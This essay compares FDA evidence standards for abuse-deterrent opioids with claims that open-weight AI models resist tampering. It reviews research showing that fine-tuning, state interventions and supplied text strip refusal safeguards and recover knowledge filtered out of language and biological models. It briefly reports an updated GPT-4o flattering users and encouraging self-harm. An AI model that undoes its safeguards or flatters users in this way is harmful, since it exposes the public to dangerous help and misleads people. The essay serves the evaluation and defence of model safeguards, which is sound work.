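# What abuse-deterrent opioids teach about claims that open-weight AI models resist misuse

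## Abuse-deterrent opioids and open-weight models

An abuse-deterrent opioid is a prescription painkiller formulated to be harder, or less rewarding, to crush, snort or inject. An open-weight AI model is one whose learned parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Both products have to work for ordinary users, but other people can tamper with them once they are released. Some drug companies have designed pills to resist tampering, and some AI researchers are now trying to do the same with models. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has spent more than a decade working out what evidence a company needs before it may say that a pill deters abuse. The methods for proving that a model resists retraining for harm are much newer.

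### Why people crushed extended-release pills

OxyContin, the best-known case, is Purdue Pharma's brand of oxycodone, an opioid about twice as potent as morphine. The FDA approved it in December 1995 as an extended-release tablet, which releases the drug over about twelve hours so that a patient in constant pain can take it twice a day. To last that long, each tablet must hold more oxycodone than an ordinary painkiller such as Percocet. Crushing the tablet broke the slow-release mechanism and made the large dose available all at once, so people snorted the powder, or dissolved and injected it, for the rush.

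FDA had expected the reverse. *Prescription Drugs* (2003), a General Accounting Office (GAO) report to members of Congress, traces the mistake to OxyContin's original label, which said the slow release was believed to reduce the potential for abuse. The reasoning was that people seeking a high want a fast-acting drug, and OxyContin acted slowly when taken properly. FDA officials told GAO that the agency had not recognised how easily people could defeat the slow release by dissolving and injecting the tablet, and they called the label's wording "unfortunate". The label also carried a warning not to break, chew or crush the tablets, because doing so could release a toxic dose at once. Such warnings are customary for extended-release drugs, but GAO thought this one may have shown people how to misuse the pill.

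Sales meanwhile grew from about $45 million in 1996 to more than $1.5 billion in 2002. Press reports of abuse began in 2000, mostly from rural Appalachia. In parts of Kentucky, a 20-milligram tablet that cost a patient about $2 could sell for $25 on the street. GAO concluded that the data were too poor to tell how much the drug's wide availability had increased its abuse. The main hospital reporting system covered emergency departments in 21 metropolitan areas, so it could not be used to estimate abuse in the rural areas where most of the early reports came from, and it usually did not identify specific products.

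FDA was most concerned about people snorting or injecting OxyContin. Its *Determination That the OXYCONTIN (Oxycodone Hydrochloride) Drug Products Covered by New Drug* (2013), a legal notice about the original tablet, links both to addiction, overdose and death, and links injection to HIV and hepatitis as well. According to the notice, some people crushed the tablet to sprinkle the drug on food or give it through a feeding tube, rather than to get high.

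### The 2010 reformulation

Purdue responded with a new tablet that contained the same drug, oxycodone, but was designed to be harder to crush or dissolve and to retain the drug when someone tried to extract it with chemicals. In water, the tablet gradually turns into a thick gel that does not pass easily through a needle. The FDA approved it on April 5, 2010, after several rounds of review.

In the FDA's announcement, reprinted in Fierce Pharma's *FDA Approves New Formulation for OxyContin*, Bob Rappaport, who headed the agency's division for anesthesia and pain drugs, said the new version might offer "only an incremental advantage" over the old one. The agency warned that people could still abuse the new version by swallowing more than the recommended dose.

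At that point the agency had laboratory studies of attempts to defeat the tablet, but no new clinical studies. FDA explained in an internal memo of March 2015 that it had not asked for any because the old and new tablets delivered comparable amounts of drug to the body. Purdue was running a study in which experienced users snorted the crushed tablet and rated how much they liked it, but the last participant finished on April 8, three days after the approval. The 2010 label therefore gave no specific information about deterring abuse, and FDA required Purdue to study whether abuse in the community fell once the product was on sale.

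Purdue told FDA in August 2010 that it had stopped shipping the original OxyContin. In April 2013 FDA approved a label for the new tablet that described its deterrent properties. This was the first such label for any opioid, according to a letter from FDA commissioner Margaret Hamburg quoted in The Hospitalist. The same week, FDA ruled that Purdue had withdrawn the original for reasons of safety or effectiveness, so no other company could sell a generic copy of it. FDA said that early studies of real-world abuse suggested a reduction in snorting and injection but did not confirm one.

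### What "abuse-deterrent" means

By then FDA had begun to write general guidance, as a 2011 White House plan and a 2012 act of Congress had directed. It issued draft guidance on testing and labelling in early 2013, and the final version, FDA's *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015), came out in April 2015. Generics needed separate guidance, which FDA announced in draft in March 2016 and finished in November 2017 as *General Principles for Evaluating the Abuse Deterrence of Generic Solid Oral Opioid Drug Products* (2017). Under these principles, a generic should deter abuse by every potential route at least as well as the brand-name pill does. Otherwise, people who abuse opioids might seek out the generic because it is easier to defeat. All of this guidance is advisory. It describes the agency's current thinking, and a company may propose another approach if it satisfies the law.

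The 2015 guidance defines abuse-deterrent properties as those "shown to meaningfully deter abuse, even if they do not fully prevent abuse". Abuse here means intentionally taking a drug, even once, for a pleasurable or otherwise desired effect rather than for treatment. The term excludes misuse, in which patients take a drug for treatment but in the wrong way.

The definition sets no minimum size of effect because FDA expected products to improve. FDA judges each pill against another product, the comparator. At first, this will usually be a conventional pill. Once a similar product with deterrent labelling is on the market, new products should be compared with that one, so the standard can rise without a change to the guidance.

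FDA uses "abuse-deterrent" rather than "tamper-resistant" because the latter term already applies to packaging, where federal rules require some products to carry seals that show whether anyone has opened them. The agency had earlier used the term for a drug, in the 2010 announcement, when Rappaport told prescribers that the new OxyContin's "tamper-resistant properties are limited".

Five of the seven types of deterrent in the guidance are distinct technologies:

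| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Physical or chemical barrier | A gelling agent that holds on to the opioid when someone adds water or alcohol |
| Agonist/antagonist combination | An opioid blocker that stays inactive if the patient swallows the pill whole but takes effect if someone crushes and injects it |
| Aversion | An ingredient that irritates the lining of the nose when someone snorts the powder |
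| Delivery system | An implant under the skin, which is difficult to manipulate |
| New molecule or prodrug | A compound that becomes an active opioid only after the body's enzymes convert it |

The sixth type is any combination of these, and the seventh leaves room for inventions that fit nowhere else. Reformulated OxyContin relies on barriers.

Each technology works against particular routes of abuse (swallowing, snorting, smoking or injecting). A deterrent aimed at a route that few people use may achieve little. FDA gives the example of fast-acting pills that combine an opioid with acetaminophen. People who abuse these pills mostly take them by mouth, so adding an irritant to deter snorting might hardly change total abuse.

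The oral route is also where the technology is weakest. The 2015 guidance calls swallowing several intact pills the most common form of abuse and states that no technology had yet proved successful at deterring it. FDA's web page *Abuse-Deterrent Opioid Analgesics* still reports that no marketed technology effectively deters people from swallowing the tablet or capsule. Part of the reason is that a pill must deliver its opioid to the patient who swallows it, and it works the same way when someone swallows six.

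To judge a product the agency looks at four categories of evidence, of which a company normally gathers the first three before the product goes on sale:

- **Category 1:** laboratory staff try to defeat the pill by physical and chemical means and record how much effort it takes.
- **Category 2:** researchers give volunteers the intact and the manipulated pill and measure how much drug reaches the blood, and how fast.
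- **Category 3:** people with experience of recreational opioid use take the manipulated pill, a conventional opioid and a placebo without knowing which is which, and rate how much they like each.
- **Category 4:** after the product has gone on sale, researchers study whether people actually abuse it less.

Results from the early categories shape the tests in the later ones. Researchers should identify the manipulation that releases the most opioid in the laboratory, then use it in the blood-level and liking studies, so that volunteers receive the pill when its abuse deterrence is weakest.

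### Weights, fine-tuning and refusal

A large language model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns input text into output text. Training sets the weights in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a collection of trillions of tokens, or word fragments. Most of its core knowledge appears to come from this stage, according to research that Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) review in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a much smaller set of examples to adapt it to a task or a way of answering.

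Refusal training is one use of fine-tuning. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, until it also refuses similar requests that were not among the examples. This changes how the model responds, but most of what it learned in pretraining stays in the weights. Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is difficult to remove once a model has learned it. A model that refuses to explain something dangerous may therefore still be able to explain it. Some developers try to avoid this problem with pretraining data filtering, which removes hazardous material from the data before training.

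With a closed model, the weights stay on the company's computers, and customers send requests over the internet. The company can watch for misuse, close accounts, and run filters, which are separate programs that inspect each request or answer and block the dangerous ones. An open-weight release gives up most of that control, because whoever downloads the weights decides what other software to run with them and can leave the filters off. Casper and colleagues consider filters valuable to release alongside open weights, but they restrain only the people who choose to keep them.

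Refusals are built into the weights, so users can't leave them off in the same way, but they can train them away. The technique that taught a model to refuse can also teach it to stop refusing, and even fine-tuning for harmless purposes can weaken a model's safeguards. Thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards are already in circulation. Among image generators, modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that practical defences can at best make the work sufficiently onerous. Similarly, FDA's definition of abuse deterrence does not require a pill to prevent abuse completely.

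Researchers usually call this property tamper resistance, a term that FDA stopped using for opioids. It refers to the effort, data or money someone must spend altering a model before the blocked behaviour comes back.

A developer who discovers a fault in an open-weight model after release has few remedies. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights, and people were downloading them more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A developer can make a model harder to get by no longer hosting it, but cannot reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have. Purdue had an easier problem in 2010, because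 pharmacies held a finite stock of the old tablets.

The stakes depend on how capable the released models are. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models are six to twelve months behind the most advanced models. If that holds, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model with filters and monitoring could appear within about a year in an open-weight model that anyone can keep.

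### How the two cases correspond

| Opioids | AI models |
|---|---|
| The pill | The weights |
| The route of abuse | The method of getting harmful help from the model |
| The label | The model card |

The maker releases the pill or the weights with whatever protection it has managed to build in. Tampering means altering either one to get an effect the maker tried to block.

People can misuse an open-weight model by fine-tuning it, by intervening in its internal states while it runs, or by prompting it as released, perhaps in wording that gets past its refusals. Prompting the released model is like swallowing intact pills, because the user alters nothing. As with pills, a protection that works against one route of misuse may do nothing against another, so a claim that a model "resists misuse" is incomplete until the developer names the routes it has tested.

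A drug maker states what the protection does on the drug's label, in wording that FDA has approved. A model developer does so in a model card, which it writes and publishes with the model to describe how the model was built and how it performed in tests. The contents of model cards vary a good deal. Casper and colleagues found that cards often omit how much training data the developer filtered out and how much computing power the filtering took, which makes it hard to work out why filtering has succeeded in some models and failed in others.

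## Testing how hard the protection is to break

Before a company can call its opioid abuse-deterrent, it has to try to defeat the drug's protection against abuse. It does this in Category 1 laboratory studies, before any volunteer takes the drug. Researchers test open-weight models similarly, by attacking the protection and measuring what gets past it, but they choose their own attacks and decide when to stop.

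### How Category 1 works

FDA's 2015 guidance recommends that the company test the formulation it plans to sell, since results from an earlier version might not apply. The company should design the tests around the pill's chemistry and the methods available to people who abuse opioids, and FDA suggests that asking such people how they would tamper with the pill may help. The tests also cover patients who alter the pill without intending to abuse it, for example by cutting it or taking it with alcohol, because that can release the drug too fast.

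Laboratory staff try to defeat the pill's protection, using both simple methods that need only household tools and sophisticated ones. They move to progressively harder methods while the protection holds, and can stop once a method defeats it. For example, if one method extracts 90% of the opioid in 10 minutes, FDA sees no need to run it for 30 minutes or to try anything more elaborate.

For snorting, the staff measure how fine a powder the pill yields; for injection, how much opioid ends up in the syringe; and for smoking, how much of the drug turns to vapour. A pill that relies on an opioid blocker may crush easily by design, so the staff need to find out whether someone could separate the blocker from the opioid.

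The staff test a comparator with the same manipulations. If a tablet took twenty minutes to crush, that result would be hard to interpret alone, but easier if an ordinary tablet of the same drug could be crushed in seconds. Since FDA sets no minimum effect, it weighs the laboratory results together with the other categories of evidence.

### The rule for generics

A generic version of an abuse-deterrent pill faces a more exact comparison, since it should resist abuse as well as the brand does by every potential route. One reason FDA gives in its 2017 guidance is that if the generic were weaker against one route, abuse might shift to that route, which could be more dangerous.

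FDA recommends testing in increasingly difficult tiers, each made up of manipulations that take about the same skill and effort. Within each tier, the company looks for the manipulation that works best on the generic and the one that works best on the brand, then compares the results. The generic can use a different deterrent technology, as long as it performs at least as well as the brand's.

The generics guidance also sets a threshold for extraction tests. If the brand-name pill releases at least half its opioid within 30 minutes in any of a tier's tests, FDA treats it as having no deterrence at that tier, and the company can stop comparing its generic with the brand. FDA knew of no laboratory test reliable enough to evaluate deterrence of abuse by swallowing or snorting, so a company may have to measure drug levels in volunteers instead.

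The rule had no track record when it came out. By late November 2017, the FDA had approved ten opioids with abuse-deterrent properties, none of them generic.

### TAR and its re-tests

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) is one of the best-known attempts to protect a model against fine-tuning. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model from Meta. They wanted to keep hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and computer security out of reach even if someone fine-tuned the model to recover it.

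They first trained the model so that hazardous text produced near-random noise in its internal states. Then they trained it against simulated attacks over 750 rounds. In each round, they fine-tuned copies of the model for 64 steps, each of which updated the weights once from a batch of examples. They measured how confidently the attacked copies predicted hazardous text, then adjusted the original so that the same attack would achieve less next time. The training objective also penalised drift from the model's original behaviour on harmless text. They hoped that a model hardened against many short attacks would also withstand longer and different ones.

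The TAR team tested the result with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test weapons knowledge indirectly. Random guessing would score 25%. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team, after testing 28 attacks, at first claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

Qi and colleagues at Princeton and Google re-tested the protected model that the TAR team had published. They ran three of the original attacks five times each with the original code, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. The TAR team had reported that two of these attacks failed and the third brought the model to about 45% on the biosecurity questions. Those figures fell within the range of the re-runs, but the best run of each attack exceeded 60%, close to the score of the unprotected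 model. An attacker can try repeatedly, so the best of five runs is a better guide to the protection than any single run.

Small changes to the set-up also affected the results. Attacks succeeded more consistently when Qi and colleagues replaced the TAR team's training software with a standard package. Without any tampering, they raised an early release's score on the biosecurity questions from about 25% to more than 45% by putting the questions in the model's usual chat format and reading its full answers. A later release fixed that weakness but was overcautious with harmless biology questions.

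Fine-tuning on harmless text, which TAR was supposed to allow, brought much of the knowledge back, so it had evidently stayed in the model. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR worked largely by making the attacker's training run unstable in its first few steps. Tamirisa and colleagues had seen a similar problem with an older training objective, which disrupted only the start of an attack, so they chose a different one.

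The TAR team's first report of its results also made the protection look stronger than it was. Of the 28 attacks, 20 used the same general method on the same dataset with different settings, and the headline figure was an average over all 28. In the team's own tests, a common form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power had already largely broken the protection, but this didn't show in the average. An average is useful for judging what careless users might do by accident, but someone who wants the hazardous knowledge will use whichever attack works.

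Qi and colleagues found a similar problem with RepNoise, another defence, which tries to turn harmful material inside the model into noise. Its developers had reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code kept the examples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, at two of the three settings the worst of five runs left the model about as harmful as one with no defence.

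Tamirisa and colleagues have since revised their paper and now claim resistance to "hundreds of steps" of fine-tuning. They report 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long, each repeated with different seeds. They acknowledge that TAR is weaker against forms of fine-tuning that need less computing power and against some settings unlike those used in training. They also thank several of the researchers who retested TAR for discussions. The table shows the percentage of biosecurity questions answered correctly in their tests.

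| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Hazardous questions, before attack | Hazardous questions, average after attacks | General knowledge, before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added protection | 70.5 | 70.5 | 67.3 |
| LLMU, the earlier method that held up best | 29.9 | 61.3 | 65.5 |
| TAR | 28.1 | 35.2 | 54.7 |

On these figures, TAR held up far better than the earlier methods, but its general knowledge score fell by 12.6 points. A version meant to protect refusals did much less well. After fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers from it succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

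Another test found a much larger loss of general ability. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps. Every 100 steps, they scored each model by multiplying the share of hazardous questions it got wrong by its score on ordinary questions. TAR scored lowest, below several models with no special protection. On average it got about 92% of the hazardous questions wrong. Random guessing would get only 75% wrong, so the model was probably failing to give a usable answer much of the time.

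The reduction in TAR's claimed resistance from thousands of steps to hundreds fits a wider pattern. Casper and colleagues report that papers on defences often describe resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while outside testers find that the best defences last only several hundred steps. These figures are hard to compare because each step uses many examples. Qi and colleagues' attacks on TAR used 32 or 64 examples per step, and at 32 a 300-step attack uses 9,600 examples. A developer and a critic could therefore describe the same amount of fine-tuning and seem to disagree by a factor of about thirty. The difference in units doesn't explain the gap for TAR, because its team first claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps and Qi and colleagues broke the protection with 1,000.

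### TamperBench

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the same set of attacks on a larger group of 21 open-weight models, each with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had given extra protection, including TAR.

The researchers tested each model against nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tuned the model on harmless data, to see whether an ordinary user might weaken the safeguards by accident. Six fine-tuned it on harmful data, and one altered its internal states while it ran. For each pairing of model and attack, a search program tried 40 combinations of settings, and the researchers kept the one that made the model most harmful.

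Hossain and colleagues measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores answers to dangerous requests from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the answer is. For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74. Among the models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with no extra protection, the highest scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. A few attacks on two larger models (32 and 70 billion parameters) reached scores of 0.86 to 0.93, so greater size did not seem to help.

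These scores exclude any tampered model that lost more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The researchers needed this limit because StrongREJECT gives higher scores to answers that sound specific and convincing, and a damaged model can sound convincing while getting things wrong. Without the limit, the version of Qwen3-8B that scored as most harmful had fallen from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro. Such a model may agree to anything and still be little help to someone planning an attack. The equivalent for a pill would be a crushing method that destroyed the opioid. Category 1 tests avoid this problem by measuring how much opioid comes out.

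The limit does not account for ability that the defence itself removed before any attack. TAR lowered the worst-case harmfulness score by 0.12 compared with the ordinary Llama model. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, against about 45% for the ordinary one. Eight points of that difference came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Some of TAR's apparent resistance may therefore be due to the model being less capable.

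Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models. No defence withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's ability. Some did better against a weakened attack, which used at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. After the researchers tuned its settings, a defence called Booster held Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score to 0.07 under that attack, where it would otherwise have reached 0.56. Under full-strength fine-tuning, the score reached at least 0.82 with every version of Booster they tried. Booster might therefore protect someone who fine-tunes Qwen3-8B on data with a few harmful examples mixed in, but it would do little to stop a determined attacker.

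A developer could honestly make such a limited claim. Qi and colleagues recommend claims of this kind and compare them to the ratings on safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The buyer knows which tools and how much time the rating covers, and can decide whether that is enough.

TamperBench's results apply to defences that train a model to refuse. Hossain and colleagues did not test models whose developers had filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data, and such models may behave differently.

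### What model tests lack

Category 1 is not a completely fixed protocol either, since FDA's guidance is only advisory, but companies and the agency start from the same published account of what to measure. Model researchers have no such shared account, and Casper and colleagues report that the field has yet to establish standard procedures for tampering tests. TamperBench and TamperTest use different attacks and different measures of harm, and their results give different impressions of TAR. It is one of two ready-made defences that helped a little in TamperBench, but it comes last in TamperTest.

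Many model tests also concentrate on one route of attack. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that defences built against fine-tuning, including TAR, often failed against methods that need no training. A test of one route therefore cannot support a general claim of resistance. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a conference paper, likewise calls resistance to fine-tuning alone an incomplete notion of tamper resistance. A generic opioid with a similar weakness on one route would fall short of FDA's standard if the brand-name drug resisted abuse by that route better.

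Researchers have not agreed on when to stop testing, either. Category 1 testing can end once the protection breaks, but a model test usually ends when the budget runs out, after 500 steps in most of TAR's revised tests or 40 trials per pairing in TamperBench. If the protection is still holding, a slightly larger budget might have broken it. There is also no accepted score at which a model's protection counts as defeated, comparable to the 50% extraction figure for generics. The choice of limits can change the result. When Hossain and colleagues allowed a 20% loss of ability instead of 10%, the harmfulness scores rose further.

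The number of fine-tuning steps a model withstands is also a poor measure of the effort needed to break its protection. FDA's tiers, by contrast, reflect how difficult the work would be for a person. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though finding suitable training data might be harder. A developer's report that a model withstood 1,000 steps therefore doesn't show whether the protection would stop anyone.

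Abuse-deterrent opioids and open-weight models also differ in outside review. Drug companies run their own Category 1 studies, but FDA examines the results before it approves any wording about deterrence. Claims about open-weight models usually get no such review before release, and few developers publish tampering tests. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language models released in 2025, each from a different organisation, and found tampering tests reported only for OpenAI's gpt-oss. The other developers may have run tests without publishing them.

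Open weights make it easier for outsiders to check a developer's claim, because anyone with the skill and computing power can download the model and test exactly what other users have, as Qi and colleagues did with TAR. But by then the developer can no longer take the model back.

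## Filtering hazardous knowledge out of the training data

TAR and the defences in TamperBench are all applied after pretraining, when the model has already learned the hazardous material. Filtering the pretraining data is meant to stop the model from learning it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" around what a model can already do. A filtered model should have no hazardous knowledge under that wrapper, so an attacker would have to teach it the subject, which ought to take more data and training than restoring suppressed knowledge.

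Filtering hazardous knowledge out of the training data is like leaving the opioid out of a pill. A drug company can't do that because patients need the same substance that other people abuse, but a model developer can filter out hazardous knowledge as long as it is separate enough from what ordinary users want.

### Deep Ignorance

The strongest current claims of tamper resistance in language models rest on filtering the training data, and *Deep Ignorance* is the main experiment behind them. O'Brien and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, aiming for them to know little about biology relevant to weapons but be otherwise normal.

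The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need a second check and went straight into the training data. A classifier, a small model trained to sort text, then scored the rest and rejected those it rated as probably hazardous. The classifier needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the language model on the filtered data. The filtering run took a day and a half on 80 high-end chips.

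For the most heavily filtered model, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed every document that the blocklist had flagged, about one in twelve, accepting that some were harmless. A milder version used the classifier only in the last phase of training, where it roughly halved the share of documents removed. They trained all the models on 550 billion tokens, so filtering did not reduce the amount of training text.

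O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, the same ones the TAR team used. Many of these questions can be answered correctly without knowing the biology. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, far above chance. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. In a second test, of 1,076 questions, they hid the list of choices and compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer.

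On the second test the filtered models scored no better than chance. On the multiple-choice test they scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended, but higher than models protected by circuit breaking, a defence added after training that scrambles the model's processing of hazardous text. Filtering did not appear to reduce everyday reasoning, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology. TAR, by comparison, had reduced its model's general knowledge.

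The researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the hazardous documents. They went through the collection twice, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and ran the attack four times using two methods. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with defences added afterwards. The attack was larger than those in ten earlier papers, whether measured in steps, in different examples, or in steps multiplied by examples per step. Comparing several measures matters because the dispute over TAR showed that a count of steps alone can be misleading.

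Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, much as harmless text had restored knowledge in models trained with TAR. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions, which is good evidence that the knowledge was missing rather than suppressed.

The experiment stopped at 10,000 steps, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) cites the result as the amount of fine-tuning needed to recover the lost performance. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms, and expect an attacker to have more trouble getting suitable data than running the training. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they contain only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material.

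### What filtering leaves open in a language model

Filtering does not stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the abstract of a particular biology paper, but not without it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. A search tool could supply such text automatically. The researchers point out that a person with the same tool could also find the text without the model, so the model might add little.

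Circuit breaking did better here because it interfered with the model's use of the supplied text. Adding it to a filtered model also improved resistance to some other attacks. But when the researchers attacked with both fine-tuning and supplied text, every defence they tried failed, including filtering and circuit breaking together. In the terms used for opioids, filtering and circuit breaking protect against different routes of abuse, and neither protects against someone who combines routes.

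Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. When other teams removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works when the unwanted knowledge is precise and appears in only a small share of documents, as with technical biology. A model doesn't need that kind of knowledge to insult people or go along with a harmful request. So a developer who has filtered out virology can't infer from that whether the model will write threats.

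The researchers also taught the models false biology in the last phase of training. This did not improve on filtering alone, and often raised scores on the hazardous questions.

Their models were also weak for open-weight models of their size, and had no instruction training, the stage that turns a model into a usable assistant. There is less evidence from commercial developers. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and trained new models on what remained. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the random-guessing baseline, while useful abilities held up. This supports the idea that filtering works before anyone tampers with the model.

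### Evo 2 and the viruses its makers left out

Developers of specialised biological models have relied on filtering more than anyone else. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, and its collaborators trained Evo 2 on 9.3 trillion DNA letters to predict and generate genetic sequences. They published the model's weights, code and training data in early 2025.

Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained Evo 2, an open model, without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, they explain that they did not want the model to spread "the capability to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses". In their tests, Evo 2 predicted the DNA of these viruses poorly, and its scores for mutations in human viral proteins bore no relation to the effects measured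 in laboratories. When they tried to make it produce such proteins, the output was essentially random. They also warned that further training for a specific task might get around the exclusion.

Two teams later tested that warning on the version with 7 billion parameters. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned it on 110 genomes of viruses that infect humans. They then tested how well it could identify mutations that help the virus behind COVID-19, a virus it had not been trained on, escape antibodies. Fine-tuning restored a small part of the model's ability. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the fine-tuned model scored 0.59, while the original did no better than chance and a tool built for the task scored 0.8. The fine-tuned model also predicted unfamiliar viral genomes slightly better than before, but its lead over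 a control model fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria was not statistically significant.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) found that recovery depended heavily on how closely the test viruses were related to those in the fine-tuning data. After less than an hour of fine-tuning on one chip with other species from the same genus, Evo 2 could predict an unseen species about as well as harmless DNA. When the researchers held back a whole genus, much longer training helped only a little in one case and not measurably in the other.

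Wei and colleagues also compared the model's ranking of viral mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation on which 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Fine-tuning raised the correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a protein model whose makers had not filtered out viruses. They reached 0.159 without fine-tuning by fitting a simple statistical model to Evo 2's internal states. They take this as a sign that the knowledge was in the model despite the filter. But the same procedure gave about 0.10 with a language model that had no training on DNA sequences, so part of the score came from the laboratory data used to fit the statistical model. Still, the makers of Evo 2 had mainly checked the model's output, which could not have revealed a signal in its internal states.

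Wei and colleagues describe the recovered abilities as modest and not readily exploitable. Neither team could say how much the filter had initially achieved, because nobody had trained an Evo 2 on the full data to serve as what FDA would call a comparator.

### The protein-model experiment

Maiwald and colleagues, many of them at AISI, built the missing comparator for another kind of biological model. In October 2026 they reported training protein models from scratch in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The models followed the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model that learns by filling in hidden amino acids, the units that make up a protein.

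For each model size, the researchers trained one model on the full data and others on filtered versions. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11% of all entries. The broadest removed every viral protein along with close relatives from other organisms, about 4.8%. The researchers then tested each model on viral and non-viral proteins, measuring how well it filled in hidden amino acids, predicted the effects of mutations, and predicted which distant parts of a folded protein touch.

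Filtering worked as its designers intended in the larger models but had no clear effect on predicting mutations in the smaller ones. Increasing model size from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the unfiltered model's correlation on viral mutations by 0.196, but the filtered model's by only 0.071. On non-viral mutations, both gained about 0.23. Filtering therefore preserved nearly all the benefit of size for non-viral proteins, but only about a third of it for viral ones.

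The effect of filtering varied widely between viruses. For the largest model, filtering lowered the correlation on viral mutations by 0.124 on average, but by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. A developer who quoted the average would overstate the protection for influenza. Broadening the filter to remove 42 times as many entries made the loss of performance on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as large at 650 million parameters.

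The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins they had withheld. At every model size, this brought average performance back to the level of the unfiltered model, both in filling in amino acids and in predicting mutations. The slowest recovery, in the largest model, took 12 to 20 hours on a single high-end chip. The recovered model lost a little accuracy on non-viral proteins, but it kept pace with the unfiltered model in further training.

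Some of the lost ability came back even without training on the withheld proteins. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the largest filtered model on laboratory data about mutations in non-viral proteins only, it made up 63% of its original shortfall on viral proteins. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so a gap remained. *Deep Ignorance* reported no similar recovery after training on Wikipedia articles, but those are much further from hazardous biology than one protein is from another.

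In *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), AISI calls filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable" and adds that developers have sometimes cited it to justify releasing weights. The experiment is limited because Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and tested skill at prediction, which may not track the ability to cause harm. They also did not count the effort of finding the missing data, since most of it is public.

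### Why the verdicts differ, and what happens in larger models

*Deep Ignorance* and the protein study involve similar amounts of computing, though the first reads as a success and the second as a warning. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the *Deep Ignorance* attacks took about 10 hours on a single chip, slightly less than the recovery of their largest protein model, and either would cost under $100. O'Brien and colleagues call their models resistant because other defences fail much sooner, while Maiwald and colleagues find that a person with a small budget could undo the filter. Both descriptions are fair, but a reader who sees only the word "resistant" won't know whether the filter is being compared with other defences or with an attacker's budget.

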